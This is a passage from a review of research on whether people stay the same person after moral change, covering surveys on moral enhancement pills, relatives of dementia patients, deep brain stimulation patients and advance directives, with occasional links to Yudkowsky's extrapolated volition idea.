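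People's belief that they are already moral also helps to explain a result from Molouki and Bartels. When participants sorted traits into those they wanted to improve and those they wanted to keep, 79% of the moral traits they chose were ones to keep. Molouki and Bartels connect this with how important moral traits are to the self. But in their fifth study, people rated the traits they wanted to keep much more highly than the ones they wanted to improve (76.3 against 51.7 out of 100), so they may have wanted to keep their moral traits because they were pleased with them. Berman suggests that people also find it harder to admit to being less moral than they should be than to being disorganised, and that they see it as bad to fall below a certain moral standard but don't feel obliged to rise above it.

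### Wishes and predictions

If Sun and Goodwin's participants are typical, the "people we wished we were" in Yudkowsky's proposal would mainly be calmer, happier and more productive. Some would also be kinder, but few people put that near the top. A designer who wanted the idealised person to be much more moral would need another justification, such as an argument that people ought to wish for this, or that they would if they thought longer. The designer could still say that people would be themselves after the improvement, and Molouki and Bartels's results suggest that most people would agree, even about improvements they hadn't asked for. But people who agree with this haven't thereby asked for the improvement, much less given anyone permission to act on the improved person's wishes in the meantime.

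People may also be wrong about how they would feel. Someone who thinks he is nearly as moral as he could be will imagine moral improvement as a small change, and it is easy to feel that one would still be the same person after a small change. Molouki and Bartels accounted for how good participants' traits already were, but only by the participants' own estimates. People rate themselves above average on moral traits more than on almost anything else. If their estimates are too high, a version of them that had really improved would differ from them more than the one they imagined when they moved the slider, and might seem less familiar.

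Asking people again after they have changed would be a better test. *Moral Migration* measured participants' empathy every week for 15 weeks and found that those who wanted to become more empathic tended to do so faster than the others. A similar study could ask participants at the start whether they would still be themselves if they became more empathic, and at the end whether they still felt like the person who had signed up. Their final answers would need careful interpretation, because Stanley and colleagues' participants liked to think that they had left their worse selves behind.

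## Attitudes to drugs and devices that would make people more moral

Some philosophers have argued for using drugs or devices that act on the brain to make people more moral more quickly than practice would. Researchers have asked members of the public whether they would choose to bring about a moral improvement, a question the identity experiments left out. Many say they would not, at least when the improvement comes as a pill.

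### The proposal and the worry about identity

Carter (2015), in *Putting a Price on Empathy*, traces the debate to the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argued that drugs for raising intelligence would speed up science and give people more destructive power than human moral psychology can cope with. They concluded that safe moral enhancements, if developed, should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water," because the people who need them most are the least likely to take them. The philosopher Vojin Rakić rejects compulsion and would offer volunteers incentives such as tax reductions.

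*What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* (Budić, Galjak and Rakić, 2021) discusses some existing drugs that might count as early examples of moral enhancers. It reports that propranolol, a blood-pressure drug, can reduce unconscious racial bias, and that a common class of antidepressants can make people fairer and more cooperative. Nobody has yet produced a pill that reliably makes people good, so the surveys all use imaginary ones.

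Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defends a more modest claim than Persson and Savulescu do. By his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way she can reasonably expect to give her morally better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. He doesn't claim that she would be a better person or even behave better. In his example, Smith will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill that weakens emotions such as an aversion to a racial group or an impulse to violence. The pill has no side effects, and Smith is free to refuse it. Douglas argues that it is morally permissible for Smith to take it.

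One objection is that Smith would lose his identity. Douglas replies that nobody would literally replace Smith. People's moral psychology changes all the time, sometimes dramatically after a trauma, and we don't conclude that they have become someone else. (The later experiments in which participants counted the people in a story support his claim about what ordinary people think.) Douglas accepts that Smith might still lose characteristics that are central to how he sees himself, but thinks we have reason to keep such a characteristic only if it has some value, and Smith's racial aversion need not have any.

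This is a good answer for Smith because Douglas chose an emotion that does almost no good. It is less helpful when a trait does both good and harm, such as loyalty that makes a man generous to his friends and unfair to everyone else. Douglas's pill also removes a fault, while most of the pills and devices in the surveys add kindness or empathy to people who may not think they lack either.

*Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a bolder argument that Fabiano made in 2021. He holds that moral enhancement that aims at virtue could preserve or even strengthen the psychological connections that make someone the same person over time, because virtue and identity are so closely linked. He cites the experiments on moral character as support.

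But those experiments can equally count against Fabiano. If moral traits matter most to who someone is, then altering them is the most disruptive change a drug could make. The direction-of-change effect shows only that improvement is less of a break than decline, and Fabiano needs it to be no more of a break than leaving the person alone. The best support for him is Molouki and Bartels's finding that people who expected a trait to improve thought they would be less themselves if it stayed the same. However, those people were imagining improvement they expected in the course of their lives, and they were not asked about drugs.

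### Which traits people would change

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their minds. Participants rated how fundamental each of 19 traits was to the self. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists reflexes and rote memory as the lowest rated, and empathy and kindness as the highest. According to Carter, 13% were willing to enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, the two lowest figures in the study.

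Participants most often cited authenticity to explain their reluctance, but they thought about fairness and competition when considering which drugs the law should ban. Riis and colleagues also found that people who considered an enhancement, such as a kindness pill, morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legal, but not more likely to want it for themselves.

The 9% figure is probably a poor measure of how many people fear losing themselves. Berman and Sun found that people tend to think they are already highly moral, and someone satisfied with his own kindness has little reason to take a pill that increases it, regardless of how it would affect his identity.

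Riis and colleagues' advertising experiment is better evidence that ideas about the self matter, because only the slogan changed. The drug improved social comfort, or ease when meeting new people. Interest rose when the slogan presented the drug as enabling the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it. With that slogan, people no longer preferred drugs for less fundamental traits. Riis and colleagues compare it to a real slogan for an antidepressant, "Paxil gets you back to being you." The result fits the experiments on the true self, in which people tended to think that a change they approved of had brought out something already there. But the same slogan might not raise interest in a drug for kindness, because, as Carter points out, people see social comfort as less fundamental than kindness and were far more willing to enhance it in the first place.

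Ten years later, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) reported what looked like the opposite result in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*. They described an imaginary brain stimulator called Ceremode, which improves one mental ability at a time without side effects. They took eight "core" traits from the top of the earlier ranking, including kindness and empathy, and eight "peripheral" ones from the bottom. Of their 894 participants, 449 said how likely they would be to use each version on themselves, and the other 445 said how likely they would be to use it on other people. The device either enhanced a healthy person or repaired a brain injury.

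On a five-point scale, ratings for core and peripheral traits differed by only 0.006 of a point overall. Medaglia and colleagues conclude that, unlike the people in the drug studies, their participants weren't reluctant to change core traits. But the overall figure combines two opposite results. Their statistical model implies that people choosing for others rated core traits about 0.18 points higher than peripheral ones, while people choosing for themselves rated them about 0.17 points lower. Riis and colleagues had asked people only about themselves, so the comparable results from the two studies are in the same direction, although the difference in Medaglia and colleagues' study is tiny.

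The ratings also can't show how many people would accept a device that made them kinder, because participants were setting priorities. They had read that the supply was limited and that they should use the whole scale. Most of the core traits, such as mood and relaxation, have little to do with morality.

People's greater willingness to change core traits in others is harder to explain. Medaglia and colleagues suggest that participants wanted to give injured people back their true selves. This fits another of their results: participants rated repair about 0.63 points above enhancement when choosing for others, but only about 0.16 points above it when choosing for themselves. (The article prints the first figure as 6.317, which is impossible on a five-point scale.) Another possible explanation is self-interest. Becoming kinder benefits other people, so each person may prefer that others do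 it first.

### A pill or a video game

Unlike these studies, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, compared a drug with an ordinary way of improving the same trait. They asked 293 Americans to imagine a 13-year-old who bullies another pupil and whose school offers a four-week programme that increases empathy. In one version the bully takes a daily pill modelled on the natural hormone oxytocin, and in the other he plays a video game every day. Participants read that the programme was safe and effective, whichever version they got. In half of the stories the participant's own child was the bully, and in the other half the victim.

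Participants answered each question on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the pill far lower every time.

| Question | How many points lower the pill scored | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| Should the bully take part? | 42.4 | 1.38 |
| Should the school require the bully to take part? | 44.7 | 1.39 |
| Should children at risk of becoming bullies have to take part? | 27.2 | 0.84 |
| Should all children have to take part? | 43.1 | 1.33 |
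| Would society be better off if everyone had to take part? | 30.7 | 0.82 |
| Would you take part yourself? | 39.0 | 1.13 |

These effects are all large, whereas the effect of whether a man had become better or worse never reached 0.5 in the vignette experiments by Tobia, by Heiphetz and colleagues, or on addiction. People cared much more about how someone became more empathic than participants in those experiments cared about the direction of the change.

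It made little difference whose child the bully was, except that support for a compulsory pill was 12.6 points lower when the participant's own child would have to take it.

Specker and colleagues also sorted the reasons people gave. Of 202 reasons against the programmes, 68 were objections to using drugs, for example because they are artificial or because nothing is medically wrong with the child. Another 36 were that the programme was superficial and did not address the causes of the bullying, 32 were doubts that it would work, 31 were that the school should try something else first, and 16 were about safety. Loss of self was not among the common reasons, perhaps because the case involves a child, whose character people expect and hope will change. An adult considering a pill for himself might answer differently.

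Some of the 40-point gap between the pill and the game exists because people did not believe the pill was as safe as described. The researchers described the safety of both in the same terms, but participants often praised the game for being safe, while others worried about the pill's safety. However, people mentioned safety much less often than they objected to drugs as such, so doubts about side effects are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

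Another complaint is that moral enhancement is superficial. Participants who said what a bully needs mostly mentioned teaching, empathy and understanding, and only a few mentioned punishment. Specker and colleagues think people want the child to learn why bullying is wrong, as well as to stop. The philosopher Fabrice Jotterand similarly objects to moral enhancement in general. He argues that people become virtuous through training and an understanding of what a good life is, and that controlling their emotions can't provide these.

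One of Douglas's examples counts somewhat against this view. A neo-Nazi goes to an anti-Semitic rally, where the other marchers' behaviour unexpectedly sickens him and the Jewish onlookers' conduct impresses him. He goes home with much less hatred of Jews. His motives have plainly improved, though not through reasoning. Douglas uses the case to show that bad motives can lead to better ones, but it also shows that a change of feeling can be a moral improvement. Still, the man has seen something true about the marchers and the onlookers, which he wouldn't have learned from a pill that changed his feelings in the same way.

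Budić and colleagues used a similar story about bullying in a survey of 337 people in Serbia, in which everyone judged both drugs and other methods. Support for the other methods was again much higher (r = 0.73, where 0.5 counts as a large effect). The participants were volunteers, mostly women and unusually well educated, so they don't represent the country, but the result shows that dislike of the pill isn't limited to Americans. Overall support for biomedical moral enhancement was lukewarm, with medians of 3.93 among people without a degree and 3.48 among those with an advanced degree, on a scale from 1 to 7.

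The Serbian survey also shows how hard it is to separate people's reasons. Budić and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, and found four groups. The largest mostly contained questions about cases close to home, such as those involving one's own child. Another concerned compulsory programmes for public safety, and a small one concerned letting people take a pill if they choose to. Questions about identity, free will, tradition and unethical means formed the remaining group, which the researchers named "fear of change." People who worried that enhancement would change who someone is therefore also tended to dislike the method. These answers alone can't establish whether the worry about identity causes the dislike of the method or the reverse.

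### Method, choice and the kind of trait

These surveys seem to conflict with the identity experiments. People see a morally improved Phineas as the same man and expect to remain themselves if they improve, but they turn down a pill that would make them more moral.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because whether people would still be themselves after a change is a different question from whether they want it. Someone can be certain that a hair transplant would leave them the same person and still not want one. Participants may also have pictured different outcomes. Tobia's readers had to accept that Phineas really had become kind, whereas many of Specker and colleagues' participants doubted that a pill could produce more than a temporary, superficial change.

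People may also be less sure that someone remains the same person when a medicine causes the moral improvement. In one of the addiction experiments, a medicine that made Jim a good man seemed to change him about as much as one that made him a bad man. Unless that result was due to chance, people who hesitate over a moral pill are more consistent than they seem.

People do have views about compulsion, as the result about their own children shows, but whether they have a choice explains little of the remaining reluctance. The gap between the pill and the game was 42 points when the bully could decide whether to take part and 45 when he couldn't. It was still 39 when participants considered taking part voluntarily themselves. Riis and colleagues' participants were also free to decide, and over 85% turned down an increase in empathy.

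The method matters much more. When Specker and colleagues changed only the method, keeping the trait, the stated safety and the stated effect the same, the answers moved by about 40 points on most questions. The popularity of empathy in *Moral Migration*, where the researchers didn't mention drugs, also suggests that the method matters. In *Moral Framing and Mechanisms Influence Public Willingness to Optimize Cognition*, Haslam, Yaden and Medaglia studied 1,328 people and found that thinking about morality made them less willing to improve their minds by any method, especially by brain stimulation.

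Yet people don't object to every technology that alters the body. For *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,556 people in the United States about implants and genetic changes that would improve their looks, health or productivity. About 53% said they would use the technology described to them, and genetic changes were, if anything, slightly more popular than implants. Describing the same change as enhancing people rather than restoring them lowered the figure by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did.

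For health and productivity technologies, 28% of people would refuse to use them however large the benefit. Describing the technology as an enhancement raised this share by about nine percentage points, while severe side effects raised it by only 3.5. Those who refused often wrote about human nature and moral limits, but most didn't want to stop others from using the technology. The survey didn't include moral enhancement, but it shows that many people refuse improvements that aren't meant to change their character. Someone who refuses a kindness pill may therefore not be protecting their character in particular.

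Method can't be the whole explanation, because people who are willing to take a pill for concentration are much less willing to take one for kindness. Identity is most likely to matter here. Riis and colleagues' participants mentioned authenticity, and a slogan about enabling the self changed their minds. But when Berman and Sun asked about improvement without drugs, people showed no sign of protecting the traits that many other traits depend on. Perhaps people feel protective of a moral trait only when a drug would change it. A man who becomes kinder by taking a tablet may wonder whether the kindness is his, whereas he could take credit for it if he had become kinder by visiting a lonely neighbour every week.

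To test whether people mainly dislike drugs or fear that a drug would make their character less their own, researchers would have to offer them either a pill or a course of practice to improve either kindness or concentration. If people mainly dislike drugs, they should prefer practice to the pill by about the same margin for both traits. If they fear for their character, the margin should be much larger for kindness. Asking participants how kind they already are would show how many refuse only because they see no room for improvement.

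In extrapolated volition, an AI works out what a better version of a person would want without the person taking anything, so objections about side effects and artificial drugs don't apply, but the complaint about superficiality still does. Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" could describe someone who has come to understand why he was treating people badly, or someone whose feelings a designer has merely made stronger or weaker in a model of him. If Specker and colleagues interpreted their participants correctly, people would have much more confidence in the first.

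## Families and patients who have lived through a change

Participants in the surveys and vignette experiments judged changes that had not happened to them or to anyone they knew. Brain diseases and some of their treatments do change how people feel and behave, and researchers have asked patients and their families whether the patient is still the same person afterwards.

### Relatives of people with brain disease

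Strohminger and Nichols (2015) tested their view that people judge identity by moral character on the families of people with three diseases. The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain and can make people dishonest, tactless and indifferent to others. The wife of one man with the disease had told other researchers, "It is as if a different person has crawled into [his] skin." Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly destroys control of the muscles, so it served as a comparison. Relatives should see the greatest loss of identity in Alzheimer's disease if people judge identity by memory, and in frontotemporal dementia if they judge it by moral character.

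The 248 participants came from online support groups. They described 76 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 114 with Alzheimer's disease and 58 with ALS. About three-quarters were describing a spouse or partner, and 79% saw the patient every day. On average, they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier. They rated the patient's symptoms and said whether he now showed more or less of various traits. Strohminger and Nichols compared the 15 traits most closely related to morality, such as honesty and compassion, with the 15 least related to it, such as curiosity and humour. Participants also answered four questions about identity, with these average results:

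| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = they fundamentally change who the person is) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
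| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = not at all, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

When the researchers combined the four answers, the two dementias differed by d = 0.45, and frontotemporal dementia and ALS differed by d = 1.54. Disease severity doesn't explain these differences, since relatives thought all three diseases interfered with daily life about equally.

Many patients had several symptoms at once, so Strohminger and Nichols used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each kind of change while holding the others constant. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change, compared with 0.15 for loss of language. Memory loss, depression, impaired movement and changes in non-moral traits had no reliable effect.

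Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memory loss has no measurable impact on whether someone seems the same. Their results for Alzheimer's disease alone are less clear, with figures of 0.52 for moral change (0.56 in the article's text) and 0.28 for memory loss. The figure for memory loss could be due to chance (p = .097), but with only 114 families the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. So the study is good evidence that moral change matters more than memory loss, as in the experiments with invented cases, but weak evidence that memory loss doesn't matter at all.

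Relationships had also deteriorated more where patients had changed more morally. This connection almost disappeared, falling from 0.59 to 0.06, when Strohminger and Nichols controlled for how much the patient seemed like a different person. They infer that moral change damages relationships by making the patient seem like someone else. They also tested the reverse explanation, that a damaged relationship makes the patient seem different, and found weaker connections. But relatives answered all the questions in a single survey, so the data can't establish which came first. For example, a wife might call her husband a stranger and less honest than he used to be because their marriage has become miserable.

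None of the questions was about whether the original person had ceased to exist. Even in frontotemporal dementia, the average answer about being "the same person underneath" was in the middle of the scale. A wife can feel that her husband is a stranger and still look after him because she is married to him.

The study also provides little evidence about improvement, because these diseases rarely make anyone kinder. Relatives could report that a patient showed more of a virtue than before, but Strohminger and Nichols give no separate result for patients who had improved.

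### Patients after deep brain stimulation

Some patients get better after deep brain stimulation. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain, and doctors can adjust the pulses afterwards. Doctors usually use the treatment for Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, but they also use it for severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) when other treatments have failed.

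Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, followed 29 patients for 18 to 24 months after surgery. The patients moved much better and managed daily life more easily, and their thinking abilities did not change significantly. Yet 17 of the 24 couples had marital conflicts after the operation, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before it returned to work. Earp and colleagues (2022), in a chapter on bioethics, report that two-thirds of the patients felt unfamiliar to themselves. One said, "I haven't found myself again after the operation."

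Better health had evidently not made these patients feel more like themselves. The electrodes may have affected their personalities, but so may the sudden change in their lives. Someone who has organised his life and marriage around an illness has to reorganise both when it eases. Research has found that some caregivers feel lost when a partner no longer depends on them.

Other people with Parkinson's disease have described the opposite experience. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, participants felt they had become more themselves because they identified more with the person they had been before the disease. One called himself a cyborg but did not feel lost, and he was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes an Australian study of 11 patients and their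 caregivers, in which stimulation brought back some patients' earlier selves.

Patients with depression or OCD also often talk about returning to themselves. Earp and colleagues quote patients from a 2016 study by Klein and colleagues who felt "back to" themselves, or "back to sort of a baseline." The most detailed account is *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017), which is based on interviews with 18 people with OCD between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt they hadn't changed as people, and one felt less herself.

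The researchers chose participants for variety, and sometimes for being articulate, so these numbers don't show how common each experience is. The patients had received psychotherapy along with the stimulation. Feeling more like oneself didn't depend on a good medical result. Only 11 of the 18 counted as having responded to the treatment, and at least two of those 11 were not among the thirteen who felt more themselves, so at least four of the thirteen had not responded.

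The interviews also support the critics who think "the same person" is ambiguous. When de Haan and colleagues asked patients whether they had changed as a person, some said completely and others said not at all, but both answers could mean that they had become who they really were without the illness. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the first group was thinking of how they now behaved, and the second of their values and outlook, which had mostly stayed the same. Patients spoke up more, went to parties and took an interest in the news again, but few adopted new convictions.

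### Disagreements about the real person

A patient called Adrian lost about 95% of his compulsions after an operation. He called himself "Adrian-1" before it and "Adrian-2" after it, and his taste in music changed from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He thought he had become the man he would have been if he hadn't developed OCD at 13. His wife was glad he suffered less, but she felt he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he was annoying people. When doctors tried other settings, the compulsions came straight back.

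Adrian and his wife were comparing him with different versions of himself. He already had OCD when she married him, so she had never known the self he thought he was returning to. He could hardly remember being that self as an adult either, because the illness had begun in childhood. Part of his evidence that he was returning to it was that he now did things his father used to do.

Another patient, Janet, had become less interested in other people and less ready to help them. She had lost friends and didn't like this side of herself. She wondered whether it fitted her, but on balance thought that this was who she really was and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. Unlike most participants in the true-self experiments, Janet saw her true self in a change she regretted. Other patients were more willing to see changes they disliked as not part of themselves. One felt that her greatly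 increased sex drive belonged to somebody standing next to her, and she felt like herself again after her therapist changed the settings.

Patients can also fail to notice their own changes. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease whose relatives found them more impulsive and less thoughtful three months after surgery, though the patients themselves had not noticed. Patients can miss improvements too. *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* describes a man who didn't realise he was better until his wife and daughter told him he was smiling more. In that study, unlike the one by Schüpbach and colleagues, successful treatment tended to bring families closer.

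### Whether the treatment changes personality

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* and argued that writers on ethics had come to treat personality change after deep brain stimulation as an established fact without enough evidence. A later review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, covers 77 works, of which 65 were literature reviews, commentaries and the like, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 were original articles with quantitative data.

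Questionnaires support the objection, at least for Parkinson's disease. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found very little evidence that personality traits change after surgery. Of the traits measured, cooperativeness and agreeableness are probably the closest to moral character. Three studies found no change in cooperativeness, and the only randomised trial found mixed evidence of a decline in agreeableness. Most of the studies were small, so they could have missed modest changes.

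When traits change, the cause is hard to identify. Parkinson's disease can make people more cautious and apathetic, and the drugs for it can make them impulsive. After successful surgery, patients often take less of these drugs, and some become apathetic as a result. A patient who feels unlike himself after the operation may be noticing the effects of the disease, the medication, the electrodes or a combination of these.

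Gilbert and colleagues can accept that patients feel estranged from themselves. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* credits Gilbert and other colleagues with distinguishing two kinds of estrangement in Parkinson's patients. In "deteriorative" estrangement, patients feel that they have got worse and are powerless over it. In "restorative" estrangement, they feel that the change has brought back something central to who they were before the disease. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, reply that the evidence weakens the claim that deep brain stimulation causes personality changes but doesn't refute it.

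Whether the patient's character changed at all matters more here than whether the electrodes caused the change. If Wilt and colleagues are right that traits mostly stay the same, many patients who feel like strangers to themselves haven't undergone anything like the change in Phineas. These patients' reports show that people can stop feeling like themselves without a measurable change of character, but they can't show how people regard a real moral improvement in themselves.

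### Recovery and moral improvement

The relatives' and patients' accounts partly match the experiments with invented cases. Relatives of people whose morals had declined tended to see a different person, and most of the OCD patients who felt their lives had improved also felt more themselves. But those patients had lost an illness rather than a vice. Compulsions are easier to regard as something that got in the way of the real person than greed is in a man who has always enjoyed being rich.

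The patients also had, or thought they had, an earlier self to return to. Twelve of the 18 people with OCD had wondered which changes really belonged to them, and nine compared themselves with how they had been before the illness. Scrooge could make the same comparison, because the first ghost shows him the gentler young man he used to be. But a person whose idealised self has better values than he has ever held could not recognise that self from memory.

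Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023), in *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, found that patients distinguished the person they used to be from the person they wanted to be. They interviewed six patients and five caregivers before surgery, and five of the patients again at least nine months after the stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before the depression, but still far from their ideal selves. One said that "little sparks" of her old self were coming back. Yudkowsky's "people we wished we were" sounds more like that ideal than like the earlier self these patients recognised.

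Religious conversion or recovery from addiction could be closer to moral improvement than recovery from OCD or depression, because a person's aims may change along with his behaviour. But the timing of researchers' questions would matter, because a convert who says he has found his true self is judging by his new beliefs, and before converting he might have called the same change a betrayal. Stanley and colleagues' participants, who looked back on their own wrongs, could likewise give only their present view.

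Thomson and colleagues questioned people before the operation. One patient, whom they call Christopher, worried that he might come out of it a different person, without the same values, and decided that he and his family would just have to cope. Afterwards he said he was "definitely back" to the man he had been 20 years earlier. His caregiver mostly agreed, but found him a little more self-centred.

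## Experiments on whether the changed person may decide

Relatives of a patient who has changed may have to choose between what he wants now and what he wanted before. Participants in several experiments make similar decisions about whether a changed man can cancel an old promise, withdraw his data from a research project, overrule his earlier instructions about medical treatment, or leave prison early.

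### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's example, a Russian nobleman who is a young socialist gives land to the peasants, and his wife promises him that she will never let him take it back. In middle age, he asks her to let him take it back. Tobia notes that Parfit doesn't say the young socialist and the middle-aged husband are numerically different people, but other philosophers have cited the case as evidence that a big enough change seems to end a person's identity.

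Most readers will think the nobleman has changed for the worse, so Tobia wrote a reversed version. In it, the young man opposes socialism, signs a document saying he will keep the land, and asks his wife for the same promise, word for word, as in the original story. Years later he wants to give the land to the peasants. Tobia showed 140 people one version or the other and asked whether they agreed with Art, who thinks the husband is the same man and can release his wife from the promise, or with Bart, who thinks he is a different man and can't. On a scale from 1 (Art) to 7 (Bart), the average was 2.85 when the husband had improved and 3.63 when he had got worse.

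Tobia reports an effect size of d = 0.40 and a p-value of .019. These figures are consistent with each other but not with the printed standard deviations of 1.83 and 2.85, which would give a d of about 0.33 and a p-value of about .06. The 2.85 is probably a misprint, because a standard deviation that large on a seven-point scale would mean that nearly everyone who read about the decline chose either 1 or 7. A standard deviation of about 2.05 would produce the reported effect.

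Both averages are below 4, so participants leaned towards letting the husband cancel the promise whichever way he had changed. This is more surprising in the reversed version, because he had told his wife as a young man to regard his generous later self as corrupt.

But Tobia's participants may just have wanted the peasants to have the land. If the husband has turned against socialism, the peasants get the land only if his wife is still bound, which is Bart's view. If he has turned generous, they get it only if he can release her, which is Art's view. Someone who cared about the peasants and had no opinion about identity would therefore answer as Tobia predicted. Someone who disapproved of giving away estates might answer the other way round, since people disagree about which political changes are improvements. Tobia does not report measuring what his participants thought about land or socialism.

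### Destroying the research data

In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia describes another experiment, in which other people have much less at stake. John is a paid volunteer who lets a laboratory collect his brain scans, genetic material and descriptions of his memories and ideas. Volunteers can have their own data destroyed at any time, but nobody else can request this, not even John's brother. After John is in a car accident, surgeons save their patient by transplanting part of another brain into him. In one version John was extremely kind and the man who wakes up is extremely cruel, and in the other the change is reversed. In both versions, the man dislikes the research about John as he used to be and wants all of it destroyed.

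Art and Bart disagree again. The average answer was 2.77 when the man had improved and 3.80 when he had got worse (d = 0.52), a slightly bigger difference than in the nobleman experiment. Earp and colleagues, in their chapter on bioethics, write that participants tended to deny the cruel man the right to destroy the data. The average doesn't support this, since 3.80 is slightly on the side of allowing him to. Answers were widely spread, though, so many people must have sided with Bart.

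Both experiments combine two questions that participants might answer differently. Art thinks that the man is still John and should therefore be allowed to have the data destroyed. Bart thinks that John has died and that the other man therefore has no such right. Some participants may have thought that the man was John but that nobody should make an irreversible decision just after brain surgery. Others may have thought that John was gone but that the survivor should control genetic data about his own body. Participants could not express either of these views. Those who disliked giving a cruel man what he wanted could also have moved towards Bart without believing that anyone had died.

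Tobia concludes that the direction of a change affects judgments of identity, which then affect judgments about what the person may do. But he did not ask about the two separately, which he would have needed to do, at least, to support this conclusion. Everett and colleagues asked separately about identity and duty in their second brain-swap study. People felt less of a duty to a changed partner but were not measurably less inclined to say that he was still their partner.

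Tobia says he is most interested in the kind of identity that Locke called "forensic," on which responsibility, blame and praise depend. If calling someone "the same person" in this sense already means that he has John's rights and debts, it is less strange to ask about sameness and permission in one question. But then sameness can't explain permission, because the two judgments are partly the same.

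### Lawyers and everyone else

Dranseika, Hannikainen and colleagues, including Tobia, repeated the data experiment in several countries and added a group of lawyers. The results are in an unpublished manuscript from 2021, which Earp and colleagues summarise without giving averages. Lay people's answers in a wide range of cultures depended on whether the man had become kind or cruel. The lawyers tended to say that he was still John either way, but they too were surer of it when he had become kind.

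Lawyers deal with rights that don't depend on good character. A cruel man owns his house and can sue his neighbour, and he has as much interest as a kind man in who holds his genetic data. So it isn't surprising that the lawyers mostly treated both men as John. It is more surprising that their training didn't remove the difference altogether, though a lawyer may be certain that the cruel man has the right and still feel less comfortable saying so.

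Earp and colleagues call the lay view paternalistic. That term fits only if people were protecting the original John from the cruel man who replaced him, since the refusal does not benefit the cruel man himself. The researchers say officials could respond to the disagreement by explaining the legal idea of a person to the public, or lawmakers could decide that idea doesn't suit research and change it.

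Which response is better depends on how much weight the public's answers deserve. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* that ordinary people's consistent judgments give some support to a moral claim but are never enough on their own to settle what anyone should do. Such judgments deserve less weight if there is evidence that they depend on something irrelevant. Here they depend on whether the man is nice, which seems irrelevant to whether he may withdraw his own data. If niceness mattered, the right to withdraw would be fragile, because volunteers could lose it by becoming unpleasant.

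### Old instructions and new wishes in dementia

The question arises in practice with dementia patients. Earp and colleagues describe a study about a woman who signed an advance directive while she could still make her own decisions, refusing treatment if she fell ill in certain circumstances. Now she has late-stage dementia and those circumstances have arisen, but the illness is easy to cure and her life seems happy. Participants said whether doctors should follow the directive and whether she was "still her true self." Of those who thought she was, almost all wanted the doctors to ignore the directive and treat her.

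Some philosophers argue that a directive binds a patient only if she is still the person who signed it. The participants, however, seem to have taken her being the same person as a reason to follow her current wishes. If both were right, a directive would never apply, because it would not bind a patient who had become someone else, and a patient who was still the same person could overrule it.

One solution is to distinguish the individual from the true self. The woman is the same individual throughout, so the directive is hers. But whether doctors should still follow it could depend on whether the illness has destroyed what people consider her true self. On this view, directives would apply to exactly those patients whose families say they are no longer themselves. This study alone doesn't show that people think this way. Participants who couldn't bear to let a happy woman die of a curable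 illness had a good reason to say she was still herself, so they may have decided that she should be treated before they judged whether her true self remained.

Everyone in that study decided for somebody else, but in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans aged about 50 or younger to make a decision about medical treatment for their own future selves, their best friends or a stranger called Robin. Participants first chose whether they would want treatment for themselves, or for the friend, if dementia were followed by a second illness that was fatal without treatment and probably curable with it. For Robin, the researchers assigned a preference at random. Everyone then watched a 30-second time-lapse video of nature, meant to suggest that many years had passed. In the scenario that followed,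 the patient was over 70, had Alzheimer's disease and wanted the opposite of what he or she had wanted before. Patients who now wanted treatment were described as generally happy, and those who now refused it as generally depressed.

| Patient | Followed a new wish for treatment | Followed a new wish to refuse treatment | Still the true self, when the new wish was for treatment | Still the true self, when the new wish was to refuse |
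|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% | 75% | 59% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% | 51% | 53% |

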